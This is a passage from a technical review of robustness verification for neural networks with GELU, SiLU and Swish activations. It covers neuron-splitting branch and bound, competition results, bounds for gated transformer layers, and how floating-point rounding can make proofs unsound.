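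If all $d$ inputs have equal shares, the input score is close to $1/d$ of the total gap. With 17 inputs, halving one removes about 5.8% of the gap, so a neuron split is chosen only if a single neuron causes more than about 7.7% of the gap. This explains why 99.6% of the splits for the simulated robot were input splits. For a CIFAR10 image with 3,072 inputs, an input split removes about 0.03% of the gap, so a neuron split is chosen if a single neuron causes more than about 0.04%. In a network with 400 hidden neurons, the average neuron causes 0.25% of the gap.

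The image experiments are consistent with this estimate. BernBRS made about 400 splits per run. The older method, which splits only the input box, made a median of 4,095 splits in roughly the same time, and in 105 of 108 runs it could not rule out any part of the box. If it divides the box evenly, 4,095 splits are only twelve rounds of halving, and even the smallest images have 784 inputs. But BernBRS also works backwards from the target and can restrict many neurons at once, so neuron splits may account for only part of its advantage.

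The score should work for GELU too, since halving a GELU interval also reduces the distance between parallel lines about fourfold. It would no longer be exact for a verifier like α-CROWN, which gives the upper and lower lines different slopes. The output bounds then have different coefficients, and the gap between them depends on $x$.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies networks that control a physical system. At each time step, the network takes the system's state as input and outputs an action, which affects the next state. The paper's verifier, CLIPPER, combines all the time steps into one computation graph. CLIPPER can split the initial state, the state at a later step, or the pre-activation of a neuron in the network.

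CLIPPER ranks all of these by the gradient of the output bound with respect to the quantity it would split. This takes only one backward pass to compute, but the gradient measures sensitivity and doesn't show how loose the relaxation is. A GELU on $[2, 3]$ could have a large gradient even though its relaxation is almost exact and a split would gain very little. The BernBRS score avoids this by multiplying the sensitivity by the distance between the relaxation's upper and lower lines.

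Akinwande and colleagues measured the benefit of splitting later states on two benchmarks, a unicycle and a system that controls a vehicle's orientation. They let the verifier create 96 subproblems, once by splitting only the initial state and once by allowing splits of later states too. The table shows the time and the volume of the set that encloses all possible final states, where a smaller volume means a tighter bound.

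| Benchmark | Initial state only: time (s) | Initial state only: volume | Later states too: time (s) | Later states too: volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 86.1 | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 107.9 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | 2,272 | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,619 | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

Splitting later states made the final set 1.4 times smaller for the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller for attitude control, but took 25% and 15% longer. If both methods had run for the same time instead of using the same number of subproblems, input splitting would have narrowed the gap somewhat. The experiment supports splitting at intermediate points of a computation, but those points were physical states with four or six coordinates, not neurons. The whole later computation depends on those few coordinates, while a single neuron in a wide layer usually affects only a small part of the result.

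## What splitting has verified on GELU networks

Most of the evidence on how well neuron splitting works with GELU comes from the GenBaB experiments by Shi and colleagues. They trained three fully connected GELU networks to classify CIFAR10 images. Each network had four layers, with 100 neurons per layer in the first network, 200 in the second and 500 in the third. The verifier had to prove that changing every pixel by up to $1/255$ could not alter the classification. It had 300 seconds per instance on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017.

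With tuned lines and no splitting, α,β-CROWN verified 44, 33 and 27 of 100 instances on the three networks. With GenBaB, it verified 82, 65 and 39.

### What the filtered counts mean

These figures apply to networks trained for robustness. Shi and colleagues trained all their CIFAR10 networks on images altered by a PGD attack, which took seven gradient steps to find damaging changes to each image. They did this because ordinary networks are so vulnerable to small changes that they could be verified only against much smaller perturbations.

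They also filtered the test images. They first ran CROWN, which uses fixed lines and no splitting, and removed every image it could verify. Then they removed every image for which a PGD attack found a counterexample. They kept the first 100 remaining images.

A count of 82 therefore does not mean that the network is provably robust on 82% of all images, since removing the easy images lowers the success rate and removing the refuted ones raises it. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, CROWN verifies 600 and the attack refutes 300. Verifying 82 of the remaining 100 instead of 44 would raise the total from 644 to 682, or from 64.4% to 68.2%. The paper does not report how many images either step removed.

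Filtering helps compare methods on one network because it leaves only the images on which they could differ, but it makes comparisons between networks less reliable. Each network has its own set of 100 images, and where CROWN handles a network well, only the hardest images remain. The drop from 82 to 39 is therefore only a rough measure of how much harder wide networks are to verify.

The best possible result may also be below 100, because some of the 18, 35 and 61 instances that GenBaB left undecided may have counterexamples that the attack missed.

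### What each part of the method added

Shi and colleagues also tested simpler versions of GenBaB. The basic version always splits each interval at its midpoint and chooses neurons with a generalised form of BaBSR. The next version replaces BaBSR with BBPS, and the complete method adds the table of branching points.

| Version | 4 × 100 | 4 × 200 | 4 × 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lines, no splitting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
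| Tuned lines, no splitting | 44 | 33 | 27 |
| Basic splitting | 64 | 54 | 39 |
| Splitting with BBPS | 74 | 59 | 36 |
| Splitting with BBPS and the table | 82 | 65 | 39 |

The zeros in the first row are a result of the filter, which removed everything that fixed lines could verify.

On the smallest network, basic splitting adds 20 verified instances, BBPS adds 10 and the table adds 8. On the middle network, the gains are 21, 5 and 6. On the largest, basic splitting adds 12. Adding BBPS lowers that gain by three and adding the table restores it, so the complete method verifies the same number of instances as basic splitting.

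A difference of three instances could come from a few proofs that finish just before or just after the time limit. BBPS and the table together gained 18 and 11 instances on the two smaller networks, which is harder to explain that way. Shi and colleagues did not test the table with BaBSR, so it is unclear whether that combination would have verified more than 39 instances on the largest network.

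They do not explain why the better choices stop helping there. One possibility is that bounding each case takes longer in a wide network. The verifier may then run out of time after relatively few cuts and finish only the instances that almost any sensible cuts would prove.

The two refinements matter much more for sine than for GELU. On a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons, basic splitting raised the count only from 4 to 9, while the complete method reached 60. A sine can have several peaks in one interval, so a badly placed cut may achieve little. GELU has only one sharp bend, near zero, and a midpoint cut often falls close enough to it.

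Cutting at the midpoint can miss the bend when the interval is wide and lopsided. On $[-12, 4]$, the smallest area between GELU's bounding lines is about 34. A cut at the midpoint, $-4$, leaves an area of about 16, almost all of it on $[-4, 4]$, where the bend is. A cut at zero leaves only about 1.5. The closest entry in GenBaB's table, for $[-5, 4]$, puts the cut near zero, so the table can help even with intervals that extend beyond its range.

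Shi and colleagues plot the number of instances verified within each time limit. Average running times would be misleading, because a stronger verifier also completes the hard proofs that take longest. Without splitting, the count stops rising early, while GenBaB continues to verify more instances as the time limit increases.

All the GELU results in the table come from versions of α,β-CROWN. PRIMA, one of the outside tools in the CIFAR10 comparison, does not support GELU, and none of the outside tools in the paper can split general nonlinearities. The experiments show that splitting improves α,β-CROWN, but not how it compares with other ways of verifying GELU networks.

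### A residual network

GenBaB's largest gain on any GELU network in the paper was on a small ResNet, where it raised the number of verified instances from 24 to 74. The network has six convolutional and fully connected layers in total and two residual blocks, each with a skip connection that adds the block's input to its output. Shi and colleagues took the architecture from a ReLU network, replaced the ReLUs with GELUs and trained the network against changes of up to $2/255$.

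This result suggests that splitting can also work beyond plain fully connected networks. Convolution may even make it more effective. A neuron in the first convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch of the image, while a fully connected one adds up changes to all 3,072 input values, so the convolutional neuron's interval can be narrower before any splitting. The paper does not test this explanation, report the total number of ResNet instances, or compare the results with basic splitting.

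### Why splitting stalls at larger perturbations

Shi and colleagues also tested larger perturbations on fully connected networks with four layers of 100 neurons. The table shows the number of verified instances without and with splitting.

| Activation | 1/255 | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 44 → 82 | 39 → 65 | 34 → 35 |
| Sigmoid | 28 → 58 | 33 → 56 | 16 → 37 |
| Tanh | 25 → 49 | 15 → 26 | 11 → 19 |
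| Sine | 4 → 60 | 11 → 65 | 2 → 22 |

With GELU, splitting verifies 38 more instances at $1/255$ and 26 more at $2/255$, but only one more at $8/255$. Without splitting, the number verified falls surprisingly little, from 44 at $1/255$ to 34 at $8/255$, probably because the filter selected different images for each perturbation size. The networks may also differ, since the paper does not make clear whether Shi and colleagues retrained them for the larger perturbations.

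One possible explanation for the stall is that the intervals widen as $\epsilon$ grows. In the first layer, the width of a neuron's interval is proportional to $\epsilon$, so with the same weights, an interval of $[-0.1, 0.1]$ at $1/255$ would become $[-0.8, 0.8]$ at $8/255$. The largest distance between GELU and its chord would grow about 58 times, from $0.004$ to $0.230$. To make the lines as tight as before, the verifier would have to cut the interval into eight pieces. Doing this for ten neurons in every combination would give $8^{10}$ cases, about a billion.

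A single cut can still help a great deal when an interval is wide. On $[-4, 4]$, the chord is up to $2.0$ above GELU, and a cut at zero reduces the maximum gap to $0.17$ on either side. The difficulty is that many neurons need such a cut. GenBaB keeps all other intervals fixed when it cuts one, so it has to cut the wide intervals in later layers separately.

The number of cases also grows quickly with the distance between the first bound and zero. Suppose every cut raises the bound by slightly more than $0.1$ in both new cases. An initial bound of $-1$ takes ten successive cuts, giving 1,024 final cases, while $-2$ takes twenty, giving about a million. Faster hardware helps only a little, since a tenfold speedup allows about three more successive cuts in the same time. Real cuts don't all help equally, but the example shows why a moderately looser initial bound can make a proof run out of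 time.

Shi and colleagues saw the same problem on two MNIST networks, a sigmoid network and a tanh network, where splitting verified no additional instances. They observed that the initial bounds on the unproved instances were typically too loose, possibly because the networks had not been trained for robustness.

At $8/255$, splitting still verified 21 more instances with sigmoid, 8 with tanh and 20 with sine. One possible reason is that all three functions are bounded. A sigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1 however wide its input interval is, which limits how much the intervals can widen in the next layer. GELU has no upper bound. On $[-r, r]$ with a large $r$, its chord lies about $r/2$ above the function at zero, so wide intervals in one layer can produce even wider ones in the next. The experiments do not isolate this effect. The paper also gives no totals for these tests, so the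 GELU result at $8/255$ may be partly because few instances were provable.

### GELU, SiLU and Swish in VNN-COMP

None of the benchmark descriptions in the 2025 report on the yearly verification competition, by Kaulen and colleagues, mentions GELU, SiLU or Swish. Most of the networks use ReLU, and the other nonlinear functions include sigmoid, softmax, sine and cosine. The competition would otherwise be a natural source of independent results, because the organisers run all the tools themselves on hardware of equal cost.

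The descriptions do not completely rule out these activations. The cGAN benchmark, whose networks generate images of a road, includes vision transformers whose activation function the report does not name. An entry that lists only "sigmoid" could also include SiLU, written as an input multiplied by its sigmoid. For the YOLO benchmark, the report lists ReLU and sigmoid. The competition uses a modified YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone, rather than one of the later YOLO detectors that use Swish.

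*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances. Its overview of network types does not list GELU, SiLU or Swish either. However, the overview leaves out five of the new benchmarks, including smart_turn_multimodal_2026, so the activations may still have appeared that year.

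The rankings therefore say little about how well the tools handle GELU. α,β-CROWN, which includes GenBaB, won again in 2026. In 2025 it solved 2,575 instances in the regular track, compared with 2,437 for NeuralSAT in second place, but no part of this lead can be attributed to GELU. Several other tools concentrate on ReLU:

- Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, tunes the slopes of ReLU relaxations. Its developers wrote it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.
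- PyRAT, third in both years, supports several smooth activations, but its description mentions neuron splitting only for ReLU networks.
- Bright, a new entry in 2026, currently supports only ReLU activations.

The competition does provide some evidence on splitting other smooth functions. Its electricity grid benchmark, ml4acopf, contains sigmoids, sines and multiplications as well as ReLUs. In their own tests on the 2023 version, Shi and colleagues found a counterexample for one of the 23 instances and verified the other 22 with GenBaB, compared with 16 without splitting.

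A GELU benchmark would also help find unsound bounds. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. One of its benchmarks, SoundnessBench, consists entirely of false properties with counterexamples that are hard to find, so any tool that claims to prove one has made an error. But its networks use only ReLU, so a tool that used the unsound endpoint rule for GELU could still pass every test.

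Ladner and colleagues describe SuperSimple, a tool that could serve as a baseline for such a benchmark. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits a neuron. By running both SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN on GELU networks, the organisers would repeat the main comparison of Shi and colleagues under conditions they control.

### No comparable results for SiLU and Swish

The GELU results are the closest available evidence of how well splitting works on SiLU and Swish networks. Shi and colleagues did not test GenBaB on either kind, Kern and colleagues tested Swish without splitting, and the competition reports describe no benchmark that tests splitting on either.

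Splitting should also work for SiLU, because its sharpest bend is gentler than GELU's. A pair of bounding lines designed for SiLU is therefore tighter than a pair designed for GELU on a narrow interval around zero. However, α,β-CROWN may lose this advantage if it treats SiLU as a sigmoid followed by a multiplication.

A short calculation shows how much it would lose. On a narrow interval $[-w/2, w/2]$, the sigmoid is almost exactly $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{x}{4}$, so SiLU is almost exactly $\tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac{x^2}{4}$. The best dedicated lines are the chord and the tangent at zero:

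$$\frac{x}{2} \;\le\; \text{SiLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{x}{2} + \frac{w^2}{16}.$$

The standard bounds for a product give the same upper line. Averaging the two product bounds for the lower line gives $\tfrac{x}{2} - \tfrac{w^2}{16}$, so the lines are $w^2/8$ apart instead of $w^2/16$.

Halving the interval still divides this distance by four, so splitting would eventually work with the decomposed form too. But to be equally tight, each piece would have to be narrower by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so each neuron would need about 1.4 times as many pieces. If ten neurons all needed fine cuts, there could be about 32 times as many combinations. The decomposed form loses more tightness on wide intervals, as in Paulsen and Wang's Swish example, so branch and bound would also start from a much looser bound.

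## Gated layers and full transformers

Language models use GELU and SiLU inside transformers. A transformer is a stack of blocks that represents a text as a list of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector of numbers. In each block, an attention layer mixes information between tokens, and then a feed-forward layer, which contains the activation function, transforms each token's vector separately.

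In the plain form of this layer, GELU stands between two matrix products (biases omitted):

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\text{GELU}(W_1x).$$

This is an ordinary hidden layer, so a verifier can bound and split it as in a fully connected network. Many newer models use a gated form instead, which *Spike No More* (2023) writes as

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_2\bigl(\text{Swish}(W_1x) \circ Vx\bigr).$$

The symbol $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each activation's output is scaled by a second linear function of the same input. This form is called SwiGLU, or GEGLU when the activation is GELU. The original gated linear unit (GLU) used a sigmoid, and *The Credibility Transformer* (2024) credits Noam Shazeer with replacing the sigmoid. *Dead Directions* (2026) lists LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen among the model families with SwiGLU layers.

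### Bounding one SwiGLU unit

A unit with a single input $x$ in $[-2, 1]$ is enough to show the steps. Let the neuron that feeds the SiLU, the gate neuron, be $z = x$, and let the linear branch be $v = x + 3$. The unit computes

$$y = \text{SiLU}(x)\,(x + 3).$$

Its true range is $[-0.547, 2.924]$, with the minimum near $x = -0.86$.

The verifier first bounds SiLU. On $[-2, 1]$, its output $s$ lies in $[-0.279, 0.732]$, and any tangent line is a valid lower bound. The linear branch lies in $[1, 4]$. The product of two intervals has its extremes at the corners, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of $-0.279 \times 4 = -1.116$.

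With ReLU instead of SiLU, the lower limit would be 0 however large $v$ became. With SiLU, the linear branch magnifies the dip, so if $v$ could reach 40, the lower limit would be about $-11.2$, although SiLU alone never falls below $-0.279$. The sign of $v$ also determines which limit the dip affects. If the linear branch were $-(x+3)$, the unit would reach $0.547$, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. A ReLU unit with that branch would never exceed 0.

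Lines give a tighter bound. One of the two lower bounds for a product that Shi and colleagues use becomes

$$s\,v \;\ge\; 1 \cdot s \;-\; 0.279\,v \;+\; 0.279.$$

The coefficient of $s$ is the lower limit of $v$, which is positive here, so the verifier replaces $s$ with SiLU's lower line. If $v$ could be negative, the coefficient would be negative and only the upper line would be safe. The coefficient of $v$ is the lower limit of SiLU, and it would be zero if the layer used a ReLU instead.

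Substituting $v = x + 3$ and the tangent with slope $0.279$, which touches SiLU at about $-0.46$, cancels $x$ and leaves $y \ge -0.608$. The lines reduce the error from $0.57$ to $0.06$ because they account for $v$ being small where SiLU is lowest.

The remaining error comes entirely from the product. The tangent touches SiLU where the bound is lowest, so even a perfect enclosure of SiLU would give $-0.608$ with this product bound. Better activation bounds therefore have a limited effect in a gated layer.

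### What a split on the gate neuron leaves loose

Suppose the verifier splits the gate neuron's interval at $-1$ and, like GenBaB, leaves all other intervals unchanged. In the branch $x \le -1$, the bound rises to $-0.548$ once the verifier adds that inequality as a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier. In the branch $x \ge -1$, the bound stays at $-0.608$ because the product bound still uses the old intervals for SiLU's output and for $v$.

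In this second case, SiLU's output is actually at least $-0.269$ and $v$ is at least 2. Updating only the interval of SiLU's output would raise the bound to $-0.592$, while updating only that of $v$ would raise it to $-0.552$, close to the true minimum. So most of the error remaining after the cut comes from the outdated interval of the linear branch.

Updating $v$ is easy in this example because $z$ and $v$ depend on a single number. In a real layer, they are different linear functions of a vector with hundreds of entries, so splitting $z$ may barely narrow the range of $v$. The verifier would then have to split $v$ separately.

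*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average distance between a product and the best plane above or below it equals the half-width of one factor's interval times the half-width of the other's. Halving the range of SiLU's output therefore halves the average error, and halving the range of $v$ as well reduces it to a quarter of the original. GenBaB can split both ranges because it treats every input to a nonlinear operation as a candidate for splitting. A SwiGLU unit has three such inputs ($z$, SiLU's output and $v$), while a plain GELU has one.

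The slope of a gated unit also has no global bound. GELU's slope never exceeds $1.129$, but the slope of a SwiGLU unit grows with $v$. *Hista and Numca* (2026) notes that the derivative of SwiGLU is bounded on any closed and bounded region but not on the whole space. A method that relies on a Lipschitz constant, such as SOL, would therefore first need intervals for both $z$ and $v$.

The closest tests of splitting on such products come from LSTMs. On an MNIST network, Shi and colleagues verified 84 instances with splitting and 82 without, out of 98 that had survived an attack. On two CIFAR10 networks, splitting raised the counts from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14, out of 100 each. These gains are much smaller than those on the fully connected GELU networks. Because LSTMs repeat their products at every time step, the results are only a rough guide to SwiGLU.

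### Vision transformers with ReLU

GenBaB's best-known transformer results come from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Shi and colleagues trained four of them on CIFAR10, with one or two layers and three or six attention heads (parallel attention calculations within a layer). They used the same perturbation limit of $1/255$ as for the GELU networks and filtered the images in the same way. The last column gives the number of instances left after filtering.

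| Layers and heads | No splitting | Splitting only ReLUs | Splitting everything | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

All four networks use ReLU in their feed-forward layers, so the experiment does not test GELU inside a transformer. Splitting only the ReLUs produces nearly all the gain. Since a GELU never becomes linear, a GELU version may not show the same increase from 1 to 49.

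Splitting the other operations (multiplication, division, squares, square roots and exponentials) added only one or two instances per network. Splitting them may matter more when ReLUs are not the main obstacle, but the results on these four networks cannot confirm that.

The same paper includes three single-layer attention networks for MNIST, each tested on 500 images. On the smallest, GenBaB verified 450 of the 463 images for which an attack found no counterexample. On the largest, it verified 232 of 482 such images, up from 176 without splitting, and left the other 250 undecided.

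### Tighter bounds for attention

Attention contains two kinds of products. Each token has a query, a key and a value vector, all computed from its current representation. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the input can vary, both factors of each product can vary too.

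Huang and colleagues tightened the bounds on both products. Earlier work had used one fixed plane on each side of a product. Their more successful method uses a tuned mixture of two planes, as Shi and colleagues do for multiplication.

They tested it on networks with one to three layers and four heads, trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. The hidden size was 256 in the attention layers and 512 in the feed-forward layers, which used ReLU. The verifier searched for the largest change to a single token's vector that it could prove harmless. With a separate limit on each entry of the vector, the average proved limit on Yelp reviews rose from $0.0262$ to $0.0275$ for one layer and from $0.0103$ to $0.0112$ for three. For the three-layer network, one check took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 for the fixed planes.

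Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) derived the same mixture differently in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. They used a ReLU to express the better of the two planes at each point, then applied the usual tunable lower line for a ReLU. They tested networks of up to six layers with a hidden size of 512, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. In the best cases, the proved limit was 3.6 times the baseline's on a six-layer network and about 2.7 times on TinyBERT. There was little or no gain with one layer.

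All the networks in these tests used ReLU, and the standard networks also used a simplified normalization that does not divide by the standard deviation. The product bounds would apply unchanged to a SwiGLU unit because they require only an interval for each factor.

### Transformers that keep GELU

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with BERT-tiny and two sizes of GPT-2 (124 million and 355 million parameters), all pretrained models that use GELU. They let every token's vector vary at once. They described the possible values as polynomials in shared variables, rather than as intervals or lines, so the products of queries and keys stay exact.

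For BERT-tiny, their method reported that the classification was stable on 95% of the inputs when each entry could change by up to $0.002$. An attack failed to change the classification on 98%. For the smaller GPT-2, the method reported that the most likely next token stayed ahead of the next 19 candidates on 45 of 50 inputs, and ahead of the rest of the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens on 20 of 50.

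The method approximates the stack of blocks by a linear function and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang and colleagues estimated that allowance from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor of 1.5 for BERT-tiny and 2 for GPT-2. The safety factor makes it less likely that the allowance is too small, but samples can miss the worst input, so these results are not strict proofs. In 450 tests, attacks found no counterexample to any certificate.

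They also derived an allowance that is sound without sampling, but on a small four-layer transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. Using it would certify far fewer inputs.

Their fully proved results concern attention in the first block, which comes before the first feed-forward layer and so isn't affected by any GELU. For the smaller GPT-2, they proved that the most-attended token stayed the same in 70.2% of cases, close to the 72.7% in which an attack failed to change it. In the second block, where the input has passed through GELUs, they certified 47.9% of cases, while the attack failed in 78.1%, and the certificates depended on the sampled allowance.

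For comparison, α-CROWN certified 80% of the inputs on a version of BERT-tiny with $x\,\sigma(1.702x)$ in place of GELU. These certificates apply only to the modified network.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) made a model the size of the smaller GPT-2 easier to verify by using leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant) instead of GELU, and a piecewise linear function instead of softmax. Somani then removed the model's normalization layers. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from $3.134$ to $3.206$, and changing the activation accounted for almost none of that rise.

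The verified part is a small circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani also replaced its attention head with a short symbolic program. A solver proved that the circuit chose correctly on all 1,280 listed prompts. It also proved that small changes to the circuit's final internal vector could not alter the choice. Only a linear layer follows that vector, so the second proof does not involve an activation function. These results apply only to the rebuilt circuit, not to the original GPT-2.

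### How much of the difficulty comes from GELU

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) measured where CROWN's bounds become loose in the smaller GPT-2. The first tests used single attention heads, which contain no GELU. Each token could move by a fixed fraction of its vector's length, and Ataei compared the error of the bound with how far the head's output could move. CROWN's error was about 8% of the true movement when tokens could move by $0.1\%$, and 217% when they could move by $1\%$, so attention alone can make the bounds useless.

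The product of queries and keys causes most of this error, so the softmax is not the main obstacle. When Ataei held the query fixed, the error at $1\%$ fell to about 11%. Ataei also proved that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard if the query and keys vary within boxes, but takes polynomial time if the query is fixed.

A second experiment included the feed-forward layer. Ataei took a whole block together with the input to a head in the next block, and subtracted its linear approximation at the original input. This left the nonlinear part, which CROWN has to enclose with linear bounds. Only one token varied, by at most $0.2\%$ of its length.

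CROWN bounds each operation separately, so it adds up worst cases that occur at different inputs. Ataei calculated that this sum exceeds the true maximum by a median factor of 140. In the tests with changes of up to $0.1\%$, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times as large as the sum.

GELU and the products of attention weights and values made up 79% to 92% of the sum. The rest came from all other operations, including normalization and the products of queries and keys. Ataei did not report separate figures for GELU and the value products, so GELU's own share is unknown. The small share of the query-key products does not contradict the first experiment, where every token varied and some changes were much larger.

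Normalization is a small part of the total, even though bounding it one coordinate at a time gives very loose bounds. It requires the variance of a token's 768 entries, and bounding each entry separately overestimates the curved part of that variance by a factor of 767.

Tuning the slopes is unlikely to remove the excess. Ataei proved that for a single layer of operations, the minimum excess is the same for every choice of slopes. On single heads, running α-CROWN for 20 to 500 steps changed its median error relative to Ataei's method by less than 0.1%. Splitting can reduce the excess by shortening the intervals. In GPT-2, however, many operations contribute to the excess, so a verifier would probably need to split many neurons to reduce the total much.

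### The gap in scale

The smaller GPT-2 has 12 blocks, each with 3,072 GELUs per token, which makes about 295,000 for a text of eight tokens. The largest fully connected GELU network on which Shi and colleagues tested splitting has at most 2,000, and most of its filtered instances remained undecided. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is small by current standards. The smallest of the original LLaMA models has about 7 billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as the smaller GPT-2.

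The texts are also short. Zhang and colleagues used eight tokens for GPT-2, and a single input took about 2,700 seconds on the 355-million-parameter version. Ataei's method gives tighter bounds than CROWN, but it took a median of 382 seconds for one attention head on 13 tokens. At that rate, bounding all 144 heads of the smaller GPT-2 one after another would take about 15 hours and still would not bound the model's output.

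The allowed changes are small as well. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changing each entry by $0.001$ to $0.002$ covers only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so a certificate for such a region does not cover replacing even one word. None of these transformer experiments includes a SwiGLU or GEGLU layer, so they do not show how well the bounds would work on the feed-forward layers of a model like LLaMA.

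## Rounding errors and the two formulas for GELU

The bounds described so far hold for exact real arithmetic, but the programs that run and verify networks round after almost every operation. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps about seven significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In this format $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. The program that runs a network can therefore violate a property that a verifier has correctly proved for the mathematical network.

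*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that existing sound verifiers wrongly bound the full-precision model instead of the network that people deploy. Jia and Rinard had already used numerical error to refute robustness claims in 2020, as George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean*. Most rounding errors are far smaller than the margin in a proof, but GELU has a larger discrepancy that comes from the formula itself.

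### The exact and the tanh version

PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.gelu* computes $x\,\Phi(x)$ by default, using the error function erf to obtain $\Phi$. If the user sets an option, it computes this approximation instead:

$$\text{GELU}_{\tanh}(x) = \frac{x}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\!\left(\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\bigl(x + 0.044715\,x^3\bigr)\right)\right).$$

Both versions satisfy $f(x) - f(-x) = x$, so they differ by the same amount at $x$ and $-x$. The tanh version exceeds the exact one by at most 0.00047, near $x = \pm 2.70$, and falls below it by at most 0.00023, near $x = \pm 1.37$.

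| | Exact GELU | tanh version |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the minimum | −0.7518 | −0.7525 |
| Minimum value | −0.16997 | −0.17004 |
| Inflection points | ±1.4142 | ±1.4185 |
| Value at −2.7 | −0.00936 | −0.00889 |

These differences are large enough to make a proof unsound. The constant $-0.170$ is a sound lower bound for exact GELU, but it is 0.00004 too high for the tanh version, for which $-0.1701$ is sound. Linear bounds can fail in the same way. On an interval from $-2.7$ to some positive number, the best upper line for exact GELU is the chord, which starts at $-0.00936$. The tanh curve starts 0.00047 higher, so the chord is not an upper bound for it.

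A pair of lines that encloses exact GELU will also enclose the tanh version if we move the upper line up by 0.00048 and the lower line down by 0.00024. To go from the tanh version to exact GELU, we move the upper line up by 0.00024 and the lower line down by 0.00048.

The margins can add up across a layer. If 500 GELUs feed one neuron through weights with an average size of 0.05, a margin of 0.00048 on each can shift that neuron's bound by 0.012. A verifier avoids these margins by building its lines for the formula that the program uses. Like the exact formula, the tanh version bends downwards, then upwards, then downwards again, so the same construction works with the constants in the table's last column.

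### When the tangent point is slightly wrong

On $[-2, 1]$, the binary search for the leftmost valid tangent point of exact GELU converges to about $-1.1808$. If a program rounds this to $-1.181$, the tangent there is 0.00002 above the curve at $x = -2$ and stays above it for about 0.0006 to the right, so it is not a valid lower line. Testing would probably miss the error, because only one in 5,000 random points from the interval falls where the tangent is above the curve.

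A search in 32-bit arithmetic can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. To decide whether a tangent is low enough at $x = -2$, the program compares the tangent's height with the curve's, which is about $-0.0455$. It computes the tangent's height by adding roughly $-0.2376$ and $0.1921$, and rounding makes the result uncertain by about $10^{-8}$. Near the end of the search, the two heights differ by less than that, so the comparison can be wrong and the search can accept a point just beyond the limit.

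Wider intervals make the error larger. If the left endpoint is $-100$, computing the tangent's height there multiplies its slope by a distance of about 99, so an error of $10^{-8}$ in the slope becomes an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the height.

There are several ways to keep the line sound:

- **Search from the safe side.** Besides stopping at the valid end of the bracket, the program accepts a tangent only if it is below the curve at the endpoint by more than the possible rounding error. On $[-2, 1]$, moving the tangent point 0.00001 to the right lowers the line by about a millionth at $x = -2$, so the loss of tightness is negligible.
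- **Enlarge the offset.** The program keeps the tangent's slope and lowers the whole line. Lowering the tangent at $-1.181$ by 0.00002 is enough. LinSyn and SLiR also make lines sound by shifting them.
- **Round outwards.** The program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, instead of rounding to the nearest number.

Outward rounding needs care with slopes, because a larger slope lowers the line wherever $x$ is negative. The chord on $[-2, 1]$ has a slope of $0.295615$ and a constant of $0.545730$. Rounding both to the nearest four decimals gives $0.2956\,x + 0.5457$, which is 0.00004 below GELU at $x = 1$. Rounding the slope up to $0.2957$ corrects the error at $x = 1$ but puts the line 0.0002 below GELU at $x = -2$. The safe order is to round the slope first, then compute the constant that keeps the line on or above GELU at both endpoints, and round that constant up. This gives $0.2956\,x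 + 0.5458$.

The same problem occurs at every step of bound propagation, which multiplies and adds thousands of these coefficients. Ladner and colleagues list 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic for α,β-CROWN in the 2026 competition. Moving from 32 to 64 bits makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller, but without outward rounding the result is still not a rigorous bound.

### Errors in exp, erf and tanh

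The library functions that a program calls to evaluate the activation also introduce errors. The floating-point standard, IEEE 754, requires addition, multiplication, division and square root to return the representable number nearest to the true result, or the next one in a chosen direction. It only recommends that languages provide functions such as exp and tanh. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, the C99 standard leaves the accuracy of the math library to each implementation. The same C code can therefore return different GELU values on different systems.

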